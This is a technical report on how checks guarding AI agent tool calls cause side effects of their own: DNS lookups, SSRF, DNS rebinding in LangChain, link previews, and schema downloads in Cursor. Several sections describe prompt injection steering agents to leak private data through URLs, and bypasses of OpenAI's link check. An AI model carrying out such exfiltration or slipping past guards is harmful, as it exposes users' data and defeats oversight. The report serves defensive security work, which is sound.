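# Side effects of the checks that guard AI agent actions

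## What a check on an agent's action is, and what counts as a side effect

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. To do anything else, such as fetch a page or delete a file, it writes a tool call, a structured request to the software that names one action and gives its arguments. Models make mistakes, and hostile text in a page or file that an agent reads can steer its next steps (prompt injection), so developers often put a check between the request and the action. A guard is any code, model or service that inspects a proposed action and helps decide whether it may run. An approval is the decision, made by a rule or a person, that the action may run.

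Many guards do more than read a request and answer yes or no. A guard may contact other computers to find out where a web address leads, or check whether a file is sound by loading it into a program that executes parts of it. These are actions too, and they happen before anyone has approved anything.

### The order of events

In the simplest design, the model proposes a call, one or more guards inspect it, a rule or a person decides, and the tool runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that closely follows this order. A small library catches the tool call in the model's reply, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service, and suspends the agent. The service extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and checks the call against written policies. It then returns "allow", "block" or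 "pending". A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to decide. The automatic part adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

Commercial products have more layers. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, puts each call through six steps, which Anthropic documents in this order: hooks (checks that a user or organisation has attached), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback through which the surrounding application decides. Because hooks run before deny rules, a call that a deny rule will refuse still sets off every hook that matches it first.

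A guard can run several times for what a user would regard as one action. The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a call, block it, or return corrective feedback. After feedback, the agent revises the call and tries again, up to a limit that the operator sets. Any effect of the inspection can recur on each attempt. For agents that write a whole program containing many calls, the inspection comes later. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the finished code for sensitive tools and pauses before execution until it receives approval.

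### What each kind of guard reads

| Guard | What its verdict rests on |
|---|---|
| Schema validator | The names and types of the arguments, compared with the tool's declared format |
| Address check | The web address or host name in the call, and often the network address behind it |
| Command parser | The text of a shell command, split into its parts |
| Linter | Source code or a configuration file, searched for errors, often together with the project's own settings for the linter |
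| Policy engine | The call, plus facts about the user, the agent and the target, compared with written rules |
| Second AI model | The user's request, some earlier steps and the pending call |
| Human prompt | Whatever description of the call the software puts on the screen |

The information given to a second model varies. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the judging model gets the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments, the tool's declared format and notes on the tool's effects. It doesn't get the agent's reasoning or the text of any "skills" (reusable instructions) that the agent has loaded. Claude Code sends its judging model the user's messages and most tool calls, but strips out the results of those calls so that text from a hostile web page can't reach the judge directly. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the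 default in Claude Code* that a classifier of this kind was replacing most prompts for human approval on four of its subscription plans.

Nearly all of these guards check a description of the action, not the action itself. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this by comparing a guard with a sandbox, the confined environment in which a tool runs. For a file read, the guard has the path as the model wrote it, while the sandbox has the path after the operating system has resolved it. For a web request, the guard has a service name and the message body, while the sandbox has the actual network destination. For a shell command, the guard has a string of characters.

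A guard's designer can deal with that gap in several ways. The guard can block any call whose effect it cannot determine, as the rule-based guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026) does, including general shell commands and market orders without a price. It can ask the user, as Claude Code does in manual mode when it can't fully analyse a shell command, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Or it can judge from the text alone and accept some errors.

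The remaining option is for the check to gather more information, which is how side effects arise. Claude Code does this in a small way. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs a status query in the user's code repository and passes the result to the judging model. Anthropic documents this as a feature. It is a sensible one, since the verdict should depend on whether there is any work to lose, but it means that a program runs as part of the check.

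What a guard can do depends on how it is implemented. Often it is an ordinary program, and using it as a guard does not limit what it does while it runs. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes validators written as shell scripts, Python checks or rules for a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a hook can be a shell command, a web request, a call to another tool, a prompt to a model, or a second agent that may investigate for up to 50 turns before it answers.

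### Four kinds of side effect

In this report, a side effect is any change or disclosure that running a guard causes outside the guard, other than its verdict. The security literature mostly uses the term differently. Yuan and colleagues, for example, write of stopping a call before side effects occur, meaning the effects of the tool.

Some cases are borderline. An entry in the guard's own log that records the verdict is best treated as part of the verdict. A judging model on a remote server receives part of the conversation, but that server is part of the guard, so the transfer is just how the guard gets its input. If the server passed the text on to someone else, that would be a side effect.

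The effects sort into four kinds:

- Disclosing data. A guard looks up a host name to see where it leads, and the servers that answer the query learn the name.
- Sending a request into a private network. A guard fetches a link to see what kind of page it is, and the link points to an internal administration page.
- Running code. A linter loads a project's settings file, and the settings file is itself a program.
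- Changing stored state. A guard tests whether a folder is writable by creating a file in it.

An action can be of more than one kind. For example, a request to an internal page may also change a record there, and running code can carry out all the other kinds of action.

The disclosure example depends on the Domain Name System, or DNS. Computers connect to numeric network addresses, so software that has only a host name must first look up the address. The query usually goes to a nearby resolver, and if the resolver has no recent answer stored, it asks the servers responsible for that domain. Whoever owns the domain chooses those servers and can read the queries that reach them. A DNS lookup can therefore send information to the domain's owner even if no connection follows. Usually that information isn't sensitive, but it can include private data if hostile text has led an agent to put that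 data in the host name.

The private-network example is a case of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chose. MITRE's *CWE-918*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that retrieves the contents of an address without making sure that the request goes to the expected destination. It lists the flaw as "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology. The attacker benefits from the server's access to other systems. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that the server is probably behind the firewall, where internal services may not require a password because outsiders can't normally reach them. If a service does require one, the server may supply its own credentials automatically.

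Some of these effects are hard to spot in the guard's code, because code that reads a local file can look the same as code that sends a network request. On Windows, for example, a feature called WebDAV presents folders on remote servers much like local ones. Anthropic advises against enabling WebDAV with Claude Code, since it may allow the program to trigger network requests that bypass the permission system. A programmer who writes a check for whether a file exists may not realize that the check can contact a remote server.

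### Why the same effect matters more during a check

Suppose a guard looks up a host name and returns "allow", and the tool then fetches a page from that host. The tool would have needed the lookup anyway, so the guard has only made it happen earlier. If the guard returns "deny", the fetch never happens, but the lookup already has. The user refused contact with that host, directly or through a rule, yet a message has gone to the servers behind it, and that disclosure can't be undone. Likewise, if a call is pending while a person decides, and they click "block" after four minutes, they prevent only what hasn't happened yet.

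Approval logs don't help much in detecting a check's side effects. Approval systems record proposed calls and verdicts, and Yuan and colleagues also sign each entry and chain it to the previous one so that later tampering can be detected. But even an intact entry for a blocked call doesn't show that the check itself sent something. Singh and Srinivasa point out that a log of decisions can record a block while a record of effects shows a delivery. They therefore counted the files that changed and the web requests that arrived instead of relying on the guards' own logs. They studied where an agent's data ended up, not what guards do while inspecting, but the same method would catch both.

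Developers increasingly run an agent's tools in a sandbox, with access to few files and little or no network, but the guard often runs outside it with more permissions. Claude Code can confine the agent's shell commands to a sandbox, whereas its command hooks, Anthropic warns, run with "full user permissions" and can change, delete or read any file that the user can. A guard on a company's gateway may have even more access, such as to the internal network and to credentials that the agent never receives. The guard can therefore succeed at an action that would fail if the tool attempted it.

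Not every side effect is serious. Looking up a well-known public host reveals nothing of value, and a temporary file in a scratch folder harms no one. How bad an effect is depends on who chose the input and what the guard has permission to do. A much older problem in computer security depends on the same two facts.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells what it calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a system directory. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file in the same directory. To let the compiler update this file, they gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

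The company's billing records were also in that directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had its licence and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to files in all other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse the system directory, because some users have legitimate access to it, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare's rules for when a program could open a file grew with each patch until they needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from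 two sources", the user who invoked it and its own licence, and that its request to the operating system didn't show which one it was using. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff granted the licence.

A guard that acts is in the same position as the compiler. It has its own authority, such as a network location, stored credentials or the user's file permissions. It also receives a name from outside, which may be an address, a path or a file to examine. If the guard uses its authority to investigate that name, whoever chose the name can influence how that authority is used. When an agent reads web pages, the author of a page may be the one who chose the name. The guard is arguably in a worse position than the compiler because its purpose is to receive hostile names, which reached the compiler only by accident.

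Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is the same fault on a network. The weakness catalogue lists it under *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*. In GCVE's copy of the entry, this category covers products that forward a request without preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source.

### Guards that fail without acting

Two other faults in guards are distinct from side effects and get much more attention. One is a wrong verdict, which causes harm by letting a tool run when it shouldn't or stopping it when it should run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the ShellSieve project tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Guards also flag harmless calls. Yuan and colleagues' system flagged six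 of the 500 it inspected, all legitimate database queries that resembled an attack. Anthropic says in its documentation that its judging model "does not guarantee safety".

The other fault lies in the prompt that asks a person for approval. If the dialog cuts off the end of a long command, or shows a friendly summary instead of the real arguments, the software performs a different action from the one the person thought they were approving. Here too, the harm comes from the tool after an approval, even though the approval was badly informed.

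This report covers guards whose checks have side effects. A check has a side effect if it would change something outside the guard even if the verdict were right and the tool never ran. For example, a guard that fetches a page from an internal server and then correctly refuses the call has a side effect. A guard that approves a dangerous command after reading only its text does not, even though its verdict is wrong.

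## Looking up and fetching web addresses in order to check them

Suppose an accounting firm emails a client a link to its quarterly report, and the client's AI agent, which reads the mailbox, proposes to open it. The link has three parts. The host name belongs to a file-sharing service, the path names the report, and the query string at the end contains a long random code that lets anyone with the link open the file. There is nothing wrong with this link. A guard can't know that yet, though, so it may run some or all of these checks first:

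| Check | Who receives what | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the text of the link | Nobody receives anything | Nothing |
| Look up the host name in DNS | The resolver, and often the domain's own name servers, receive the host name | The resolver stores the answer for a while |
| Query a blocklist | The list's operator receives the host name or the whole link | The operator's logs |
| Send a test request | The file service receives the whole link, the guard's network address and the time | The service may mark the report as read, or use up a link that works only once |
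| Build a preview | The file service receives the link again, and other hosts may receive requests for images | The same as for a test request |

In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Shilkov (2025) watched Anthropic's coding agent run and found that its page-reading tool, WebFetch, parses the link, checks the site against a list held by Anthropic, and then fetches the page without a separate test request. Parsing limits links to about 2,000 characters, switches unencrypted links to encrypted ones, and removes any login details.

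All of that only processes text, so it has no side effects, but it can still produce a wrong verdict. For example, the same numeric address can be written in several ways. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the security guidance for a standard that connects agents to outside tools, advises developers not to write their own code for recognising private addresses, because attackers use spellings that such code often misses.

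### Looking up a name to see whether it is private

Many guards have a rule against contacting machines on the organisation's own network. The rule is easy to apply to a numeric address, because internet standards reserve certain ranges for private networks. It is harder to apply to a host name, because the owner of a domain decides which numeric address each name leads to and can choose a private one. A name that looks like an ordinary public site may lead to a payroll server on the guard's own network. The guard has to look up the name before it can apply the rule, and the lookup sends a query outside the organisation.

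This hardly matters for the report link, because thousands of people use the file service and the query usually comes from a resolver's address instead of the company's. It matters more if the host name contains private data, because the lookup would deliver that data whether or not the link passes the check.

Lookups can also reveal more together than separately. The evidence comes from web browsers, which used to look up names early for speed, a practice called DNS prefetching. According to Mozilla's *Firefox3.1/DNS Prefetching Security Review*, lookups use little bandwidth, so it was sometimes worth starting them speculatively during idle time. Firefox and Chrome both did this by default for the links on a page, before the user clicked any of them.

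Krishnan and Monrose examined the consequences in *DNS Prefetching and Its Privacy Implications* (2010). A page of about ten Google results set off an average of 15 lookups in Chrome and 12 in Firefox. Chrome also looked up its guesses while the user was still typing an address, and more than 95% of the lookups in the typing test were for names that didn't exist. Names from the same page enter the resolver's cache within moments of each other, so Krishnan and Monrose grouped the cached names by age and used the words in them to guess the search that had produced each group.

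They tried this on 50 searches that they had run through their department's resolver. With a snapshot of the stored names every five minutes, the guesses scored 85% true positives and 3% false positives. With hourly snapshots the figures were 72.5% and 14.5%. For the search "gambling addiction", the first guess was exactly right. The snapshots didn't show who had searched, and the main version of the attack needed access to the resolver's store, which few outsiders have. (Krishnan and Monrose also described a version that probes the resolver from outside.)

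Both browsers skipped links on encrypted pages, apparently to avoid this kind of disclosure. A link-checking guard can't easily make the same exception, since it is supposed to check every link. If it looks up all the names in a page or an email before the agent sees the text, it sends the same sort of batch as the browsers did, including names the agent would never have visited.

Krishnan and Monrose's follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Performance, Security and Privacy Implications*, found that prefetching also noticeably increased the load on name servers, with questionable benefits. *DNS Prefetching Implications* (Willison, 2011) reports that prefetching caused an extra 10 billion queries a month for the art site deviantART, which gave each user a separate host name. Disabling it saved the site $1,600 a month, so the harm was fairly minor.

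### A second lookup can give a different answer

A guard may look up a host name, find a public address and return "allow", but the tool looks up the name again when it fetches the page. The domain's owner controls both answers and can tell resolvers to keep an answer for only a few seconds, so the second lookup may give a private address. This is DNS rebinding, an example of a check-to-use gap, which is an interval in which the thing checked can change before it is used.

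LangChain, a framework for building agents, had a flaw of this type in 2026, in code that its developers had added to fix an earlier flaw. The earlier flaw was in how LangChain counted tokens, the units in which AI models process text and images. A program may count a message's tokens in advance, for instance to see whether the message fits a budget, and the count for an image depends on its dimensions. LangChain's counter for OpenAI models therefore downloaded images to measure them. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-26013* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, the counter did not validate the images' addresses. Anyone who could put an image address into a message could make the application's server send a request to a destination of their choice, including one on its internal network.

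Token counting is a guard only when a program uses the count to decide whether a request may go ahead. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws, lists logging, metrics and token budgeting as places where the count may run without a call to a model. A developer reviewing such code for network access could easily overlook a function whose name suggests that it only counts tokens.

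OSV rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The attacker never received the response, anything that wasn't an image caused an error, and a five-second timeout limited the waste of resources. The developers fixed the flaw in langchain-openai 1.1.9, which requires langchain-core 1.2.11. The new code refused to fetch from private addresses or from cloud metadata services, which supply credentials to programs running on rented machines. It also limited downloads to 50 megabytes and let developers turn off image fetching.

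But the new address check and the download looked up the host name separately. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026), published in April, explains that the name could therefore resolve to a public address during the check and a private one during the download. The impact was again low, at 3.1, because the code used the response only to read the image's dimensions. An attacker might still have been able to tell from timing or errors whether an internal machine was accepting connections. Neither OSV nor GitLab reports that anyone exploited these flaws.

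The second repair, in langchain-openai 1.1.14, makes the download connect to the numeric address that has already passed the check. It also stops following redirects, as GCVE's *GHSA-r7w7-9xr2-qq2r* (2026) records. Reusing the checked address closes the gap, since there is no second lookup that could return a different one. A guard built this way gives a more reliable verdict, but the domain's owner can still see the first lookup.

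### Blocklists and link scanners

A public address can still belong to a dangerous site, so the guard may next consult a blocklist. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation, before Claude Code's WebFetch tool fetches a page, it sends the host name to an Anthropic server, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites. The request leaves out the path, the query string and the contents of the page. For the report link, Anthropic would receive the name of the file-sharing service but not the name of the report or the code that opens it. The tool stores each result for five minutes, so fetching several pages from one site within that time requires only one request to Anthropic.

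The blocklist server counts as part of the guard, like a remote judging model, so the query isn't strictly a side effect, but that distinction won't matter much to some customers. When companies run Claude through another provider, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, Claude Code turns off telemetry and error reporting by default. The host-name check still runs, and it has a separate switch because the general switch for non-essential traffic doesn't affect it. A company that had reviewed only the general setting could reasonably believe that it had stopped this kind of traffic. A host name can reveal a lot if it includes the name of an unannounced product, though the name of a popular file service reveals little.

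Turning the check off also has a drawback, because WebFetch will then try any address without checking it against the list. Anthropic recommends permission rules for customers who still need to restrict which sites Claude can reach. If the check is on but the company's network blocks Anthropic's server, fetches fail. This is safer than allowing unchecked fetches, but it may tempt an administrator to disable the check.

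Sending only the host name also makes the check less precise. A file-sharing service may hold both the accountants' report and malware under one host name, and a list of hosts has to allow or block them together. A service that scans individual links can separate them, but it needs the whole link, and in this example the code in the link is the only thing protecting the file. If the scanner publishes the links it receives, anyone who searches its records can open the report. *The Silent Spill* (2026) studies such leaks by measuring sensitive data in public collections of web addresses. It cites an earlier report on how security tools can leak sensitive links through the scanning service urlscan.io.

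A guard could avoid both problems by downloading the list and checking links against it locally. Nobody would then learn which link it was checking, but the list would always be slightly out of date.

### Test requests and the rule that GET is safe

A guard may need to check things about a link that no list records, such as whether it redirects elsewhere or leads to a program instead of a document. The obvious way to check is to request the page, but the request sends the site the whole address, including the query string. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that sites commonly keep such addresses in their logs. The file service created the report link, so it already knows the address. But an attacker can try to trick a model into adding private data to a link that leads to the attacker's site, and a test request would deliver that data just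 as a real visit would.

The request may also change something on the server. Every web request names a method. GET asks for a page, and POST submits something, such as a completed form. The current standard for these methods is RFC 9110, which the RFC Editor (2022) announced. Under its rules, which Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods* summarises, a method is "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, but POST, PUT and DELETE aren't.

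This definition covers what the sender asks for, but the server may do something else. Rose, writing to a mailing list hosted by the standards body W3C, quoted an earlier version of the standard, under which the client "did not request that additional behavior and cannot be held accountable for it". By that reasoning, a guard that sends a GET request has done nothing wrong if the server responds by deleting a file, even though the file is lost.

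Something similar happened in May 2005, just after Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, which loaded the pages behind a user's links in advance so that they would open faster. In the same week, 37signals launched Backpack, a web application for organising personal information, and users began to report that their pages were disappearing. In *Google Web Accelerator* (Jason Fried, 2005), the president of 37signals explained that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including those that deleted things. The "Are you sure?" question that a web application can attach to a delete link never appeared, because it is a script that runs when a person clicks, and the accelerator requested the address directly.

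Fried told Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. The programmer Mike Rumble couldn't stay logged in to a webmail account and blamed the accelerator for following the sign-out link. Marissa Mayer, then in charge of Google's consumer web products, told Hicks that to prevent such accidents, the program skipped links containing a question mark, since a link that performs a function would typically have one. She conceded that this assumption might be wrong.

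People disagreed about whose fault it was. Fried admitted that deletion should technically have used a button, which can send a POST request, instead of a link. But under the standard then in force, GET only "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, answered people who cited this rule by pointing to the separate document that defines "SHOULD NOT". In the comments under Fried's post, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson argued that the wording allowed exceptions for good reasons. Many developers had thought a login page was a good enough reason, because until then it had kept out automatic visitors such as search-engine crawlers.

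Whoever was right about the standard, Heinemeier Hansson's point is the one that matters in practice for guards. A guard that uses the user's logged-in session gets past the login page, as the accelerator did, and will reach applications whose developers never expected an automatic visitor there. The guard can reduce the risk by sending its test request without the user's login cookies (the small records a site uses to recognise a session). However, some links, such as the report link and unsubscribe links, work without cookies because the address itself authorises the action.

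Mailing lists often put an unsubscribe address in the header of each message. Anti-spam software often fetches every address in a header automatically, so it sometimes unsubscribed people from lists they wanted to be on. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, describe the problem and a remedy, which became the internet standard RFC 8058. Before the standard, senders had no automatic way to tell a scanner's request from a person's, so many responded with a confirmation page that only a person would complete. This prevented accidental removals but made unsubscribing harder, and people who find it too hard tend to report the mail as junk instead.

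The remedy uses a different request method for each kind of visit. Scanners may still send GET requests to an unsubscribe address, and the sender can answer these with the confirmation page. To unsubscribe in one step, the recipient's mail software sends a POST request containing fixed text that the sender has announced in the message. The standard forbids mail software from sending this request without the user's consent, but doesn't specify how to obtain that consent. The request must not include cookies. The address should contain a hard-to-forge code so that a spammer can't easily unsubscribe people from somebody else's list.

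This works because both sites and scanners follow the rule. Scanners can keep fetching links because the action now requires a request that they have no reason to send. A guard for an AI agent gets the same protection if it checks links only with GET requests, but only on sites that follow the rule, and it can't tell from a link whether a site does.

Even a harmless GET request puts its input in the address, where logs may record it. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a new method that is safe like GET but carries its input in the body of the request. A blocklist service could use such a method to keep submitted links out of address logs, though the service would still receive them.

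### Addresses that lead into private networks

The report link leads to a public service. A link supplied by an outsider may instead lead to a machine on the guard's own network. In that case, a test request is server-side request forgery (SSRF), as with LangChain's token counter.

Addresses can come from links in messages, but they can also come from the login process described in the guidance for the Model Context Protocol. When an agent's software connects to a tool server that requires a login, the server replies with the address of a document about how to log in. That document contains further addresses, which lead to still others. The software fetches them in turn to find out where to send the user for authorisation, so it makes these requests before the user has authorised anything.

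A malicious tool server can supply internal addresses at any of these points. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists consequences beyond those in the LangChain case. The response from a cloud metadata service may contain credentials, and error messages may pass parts of a response back to the attacker or reveal the layout of the internal network. Some steps of the login process also use POST, so the misdirected request may change a record on an internal service instead of just reading one. The guidance warns about a class of flaw and doesn't report incidents, but at least one product has had the flaw. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-45609* describes how a security framework for the protocol fetched login addresses without verifying them.

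The recommended defences are mostly further address checks. Developers should require encrypted connections, refuse private address ranges and apply the same tests to every redirect. A domain can resolve to a different address between the check and the request, so they should also consider reusing the first DNS answer, as LangChain eventually did. For software that runs on a server, the guidance suggests sending these requests through an egress proxy, a separate machine or program that handles all outgoing traffic and blocks internal destinations. A proxy also covers fetches that a developer has forgotten about, such as one inside a function for counting tokens.

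Redirects need checking because a site can answer a request by naming another address to try, which a guard that checks only the first address would miss. Shilkov found that WebFetch automatically follows redirects within the same host but reports a redirect to a different host back to the agent, which must make a new tool call to continue. The new host therefore goes through the host-name check before WebFetch contacts it, but the first host has already received its request.

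### Previews

If the automatic checks are inconclusive, a person may have to decide, and a bare address is hard to judge. Software can help by showing the page's title and a picture, but it has to load at least part of the page to get them, so the site receives the request before the person has seen the question. For the report link, the file service might record that the client had opened the report when nobody had.

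Messaging apps build such previews for every link by default or as an option, and many people now talk to their agents through these apps. Willison (2024) described an attack in a workplace chat in which hostile text induces a chatbot to post a link containing private data, and the app leaks the data by loading the link for a preview. PromptArmor, a security company, later described the same problem for agents in Slack and Telegram, and found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. The user would usually have to click on the link for the data to leak, but a preview loads it automatically, so the user's caution makes no difference.

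No single program is clearly at fault. The agent's developers may have required approval for every web request, but posting a message isn't a web request. The app's developers built previews for links that people send each other. Willison, citing the security researcher Johann Rehberger, notes that Slack lets an application turn off previews for the messages it posts. The agent's developers can therefore fix the problem on Slack if they know about it.

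### Loading only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's approach, which it explained in January 2026, avoids most of these steps. The company wanted ChatGPT and its agents to load pages and images without asking the user each time or leaking the user's data through the address. It decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough on its own. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can sometimes route a request through one of them. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless sites, which may train people to click through them without reading.

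OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. It runs a crawler, a program that explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that same address and, if so, allows the agent to load it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

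The reasoning is that a web address already public before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. If hostile text causes the model to add a user's email address to the end of a link, the crawler has almost certainly never encountered the resulting web address.

This guard has the unusual advantage of checking a link against an index without contacting the site. OpenAI's crawler gathered the information earlier and for everyone, so the site gets no sign that this user's agent is considering the link unless the agent loads it.

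The user would get a warning about some legitimate links, such as the one to the quarterly report. Its random code makes it unique, so the crawler shouldn't have seen it. The warning seems acceptable, since the link does contain a secret. If the link had leaked into a public collection and the crawler had found it there, the agent could load it without a warning. But the secret would already be public, so the agent's visit would add little to the damage.

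OpenAI says the method guarantees only that an agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the address when it fetches something. It does not claim that the page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions. The rule also isn't designed to prevent changes of state. A sign-out link can have the same public address for every user, so an agent that loads it in a logged-in session may still end the session. The rule probably excludes most internal addresses, because a crawler on the public web can't visit them. But OpenAI doesn't present it as a defence against request forgery, and the owner of a public host name can later point that name at a private address.

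In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, the researcher recalls reporting the leak to OpenAI in early 2023, when the company showed little interest in fixing it. That May, Microsoft changed Bing Chat, which had the same flaw. OpenAI added a first version of its address check in December 2023 without explaining how it decided what was safe. Rehberger found ways around the check, and also found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't use it at all. OpenAI added further protections around August 2025.

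Rehberger calls the new method a significant improvement but not a complete solution. The main weakness is that the rule is applied to each address separately. An agent's choice among several public pages can convey information to whoever owns them, so a series of visits can slowly leak data even though every address passes the check. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either would make this kind of leak harder, though some leakage would remain. According to Shilkov, WebFetch already stores each page for 15 minutes.

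Willison (2026) reports that a demonstration attack on Claude's web_fetch tool in July 2026 extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. Whoever writes a page chooses its links, so finding an address on a fetched page is poor evidence that the address is safe. Finding it in OpenAI's index is better evidence because the crawler has no information about the user, but attackers can also publish pages for a crawler to find. OpenAI has since introduced an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing requests more broadly.

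A check of this kind protects only the features that call it, and Rehberger's last concern is that some developers at OpenAI may not know the check exists when they build the next feature.

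## Validators and linters that load or run what they inspect

A coding agent may change dozens of files in an hour, and those files can contain web addresses. Developers usually set up automatic checks on these changes. A validator tests whether a file follows the rules of its format, and a linter searches code for likely mistakes. Some of these tools only read the file, but many also fetch other files or run parts of the one they are checking.

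An agent might edit a bookshop website's build file, which lists the steps for assembling and publishing the site. Besides those steps, the new version contains a line that imports shared settings from a web address and a calculation of the next version number. A checker can do three things with this file. It can parse the text, splitting it into parts according to the format's grammar. It can resolve the references, retrieving whatever the text names, such as the shared settings. And it can evaluate the text by running the calculation.

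| Step | An error it can find | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | A missing bracket | Normally none |
| Resolve | Shared settings that don't exist, or that contradict the file | Requests to any address that the file gives |
| Evaluate | A calculation that fails | Anything that the checker's own permissions allow |

Each step finds errors that the previous one misses, so developers have a good reason to add the next. Users can't tell from a name like "validate" or "lint" how many of the steps a checker takes.

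Parsing crafted text can also keep a program busy for so long that a server stops responding. Shambhuni (2021), in *GitLab Security Release*, lists four such flaws in GitLab, a platform where teams store and test code, all in features that match text against patterns. But a parser can't contact another machine or change a record unless it has a much worse bug than these.

### Fetching what a file refers to

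An XML document may begin by naming its document type definition (DTD), a separate file that lists which elements the document can contain. The name looks like a web address. For ordinary web pages, that address belongs to the standards body W3C, which intended it to identify the version of HTML a page uses. Software doesn't usually need to open the address.

In February 2008, W3C reported that it was receiving up to 130 million requests a day for markup definitions and similar files that hadn't changed in years, with traffic staying at 350 megabits per second for long periods. The vast majority came from software that was validating markup or processing it in a similar way. Several network addresses at one company were each sending more than 300,000 requests a day, although W3C generally marked the files as reusable for 90 days or more.

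No attacker was involved, and a single request discloses very little, but W3C had to devote servers, bandwidth and staff time to handling the requests. It tried returning an error message to the worst offenders, but many of them kept sending requests for hours or days. W3C concluded that much of this software didn't need the files. If so, the requests had added nothing to the verdicts.

According to an essay at hsivonen.fi, applications around the world stopped working when the definition they needed for RSS 0.91, an early news feed format, became unavailable. A validator that fetches references can likewise fail because of a fault on someone else's server, even if the document hasn't changed.

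Some developers commenting on W3C's complaint thought the standards were partly to blame. One pointed out that the HTML 4.01 standard describes the address as a way to download the definition, and that the XHTML standard requires a validating program to check documents against it. Another said Java's default parser fetched every part of the definition, and that application developers probably didn't realise the parser made network connections. A developer who builds a guard on such a parser could make the same mistake.

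The complaint didn't reduce the traffic. Sixteen months later, Ted Guild of W3C's systems team wrote that surges were overwhelming the site and making it unresponsive, and that about a quarter of the requests for definitions came from Java. Guild (2011) put the load at more than half a billion requests a day. By then W3C was also using a "tarpit" to slow abusive clients' connections.

W3C's preferred fix was for programs to keep local copies. W3C's *Caching XML data at install time* compares the definitions to the time-zone database that an operating system keeps on disk. A program could install them once and never request them again. In Apache's *Please make catalog use default*, W3C also asked the project behind Xerces, a widely used XML parser, to use local copies unless told otherwise. A maintainer replied in 2010 that it wasn't clear what W3C wanted the project to do, and raised the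 matter of changing the default behaviour, which is a fair concern for a library that many other programs depend on.

JSON, a simpler format that many projects use for their settings, has a similar arrangement. A JSON file can give the address of a schema, which describes the entries the file should contain. A code editor may download the schema to mark mistakes and offer hints as the user types. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49150* (2025) records how this feature could leak data in Cursor, a code editor built around AI. Before version 0.51.0, writing a JSON file could cause Cursor to request any web address without asking the user. An attacker who had used hostile text to take control of the AI agent could therefore make it write a file whose schema address contained private data, and Cursor would send out the data when it requested the schema. INCIBE rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10. Cursor's developers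 fixed the flaw by turning off schema downloads by default.

In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that over six months the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and their extensions, which he collectively named IDEsaster. The schema leak affected Roo Code, JetBrains Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev and Claude Code as well as Cursor. In Claude Code's case, the response was a security warning.

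In Cursor's case, the editor checks a file after the agent has written it but before anyone has approved a web request. Schema downloads break the reasonable assumption that a local file can't send anything anywhere. A product may rely on that assumption when it lets the agent write files in the project folder freely but asks the user about every page the agent wants to fetch.

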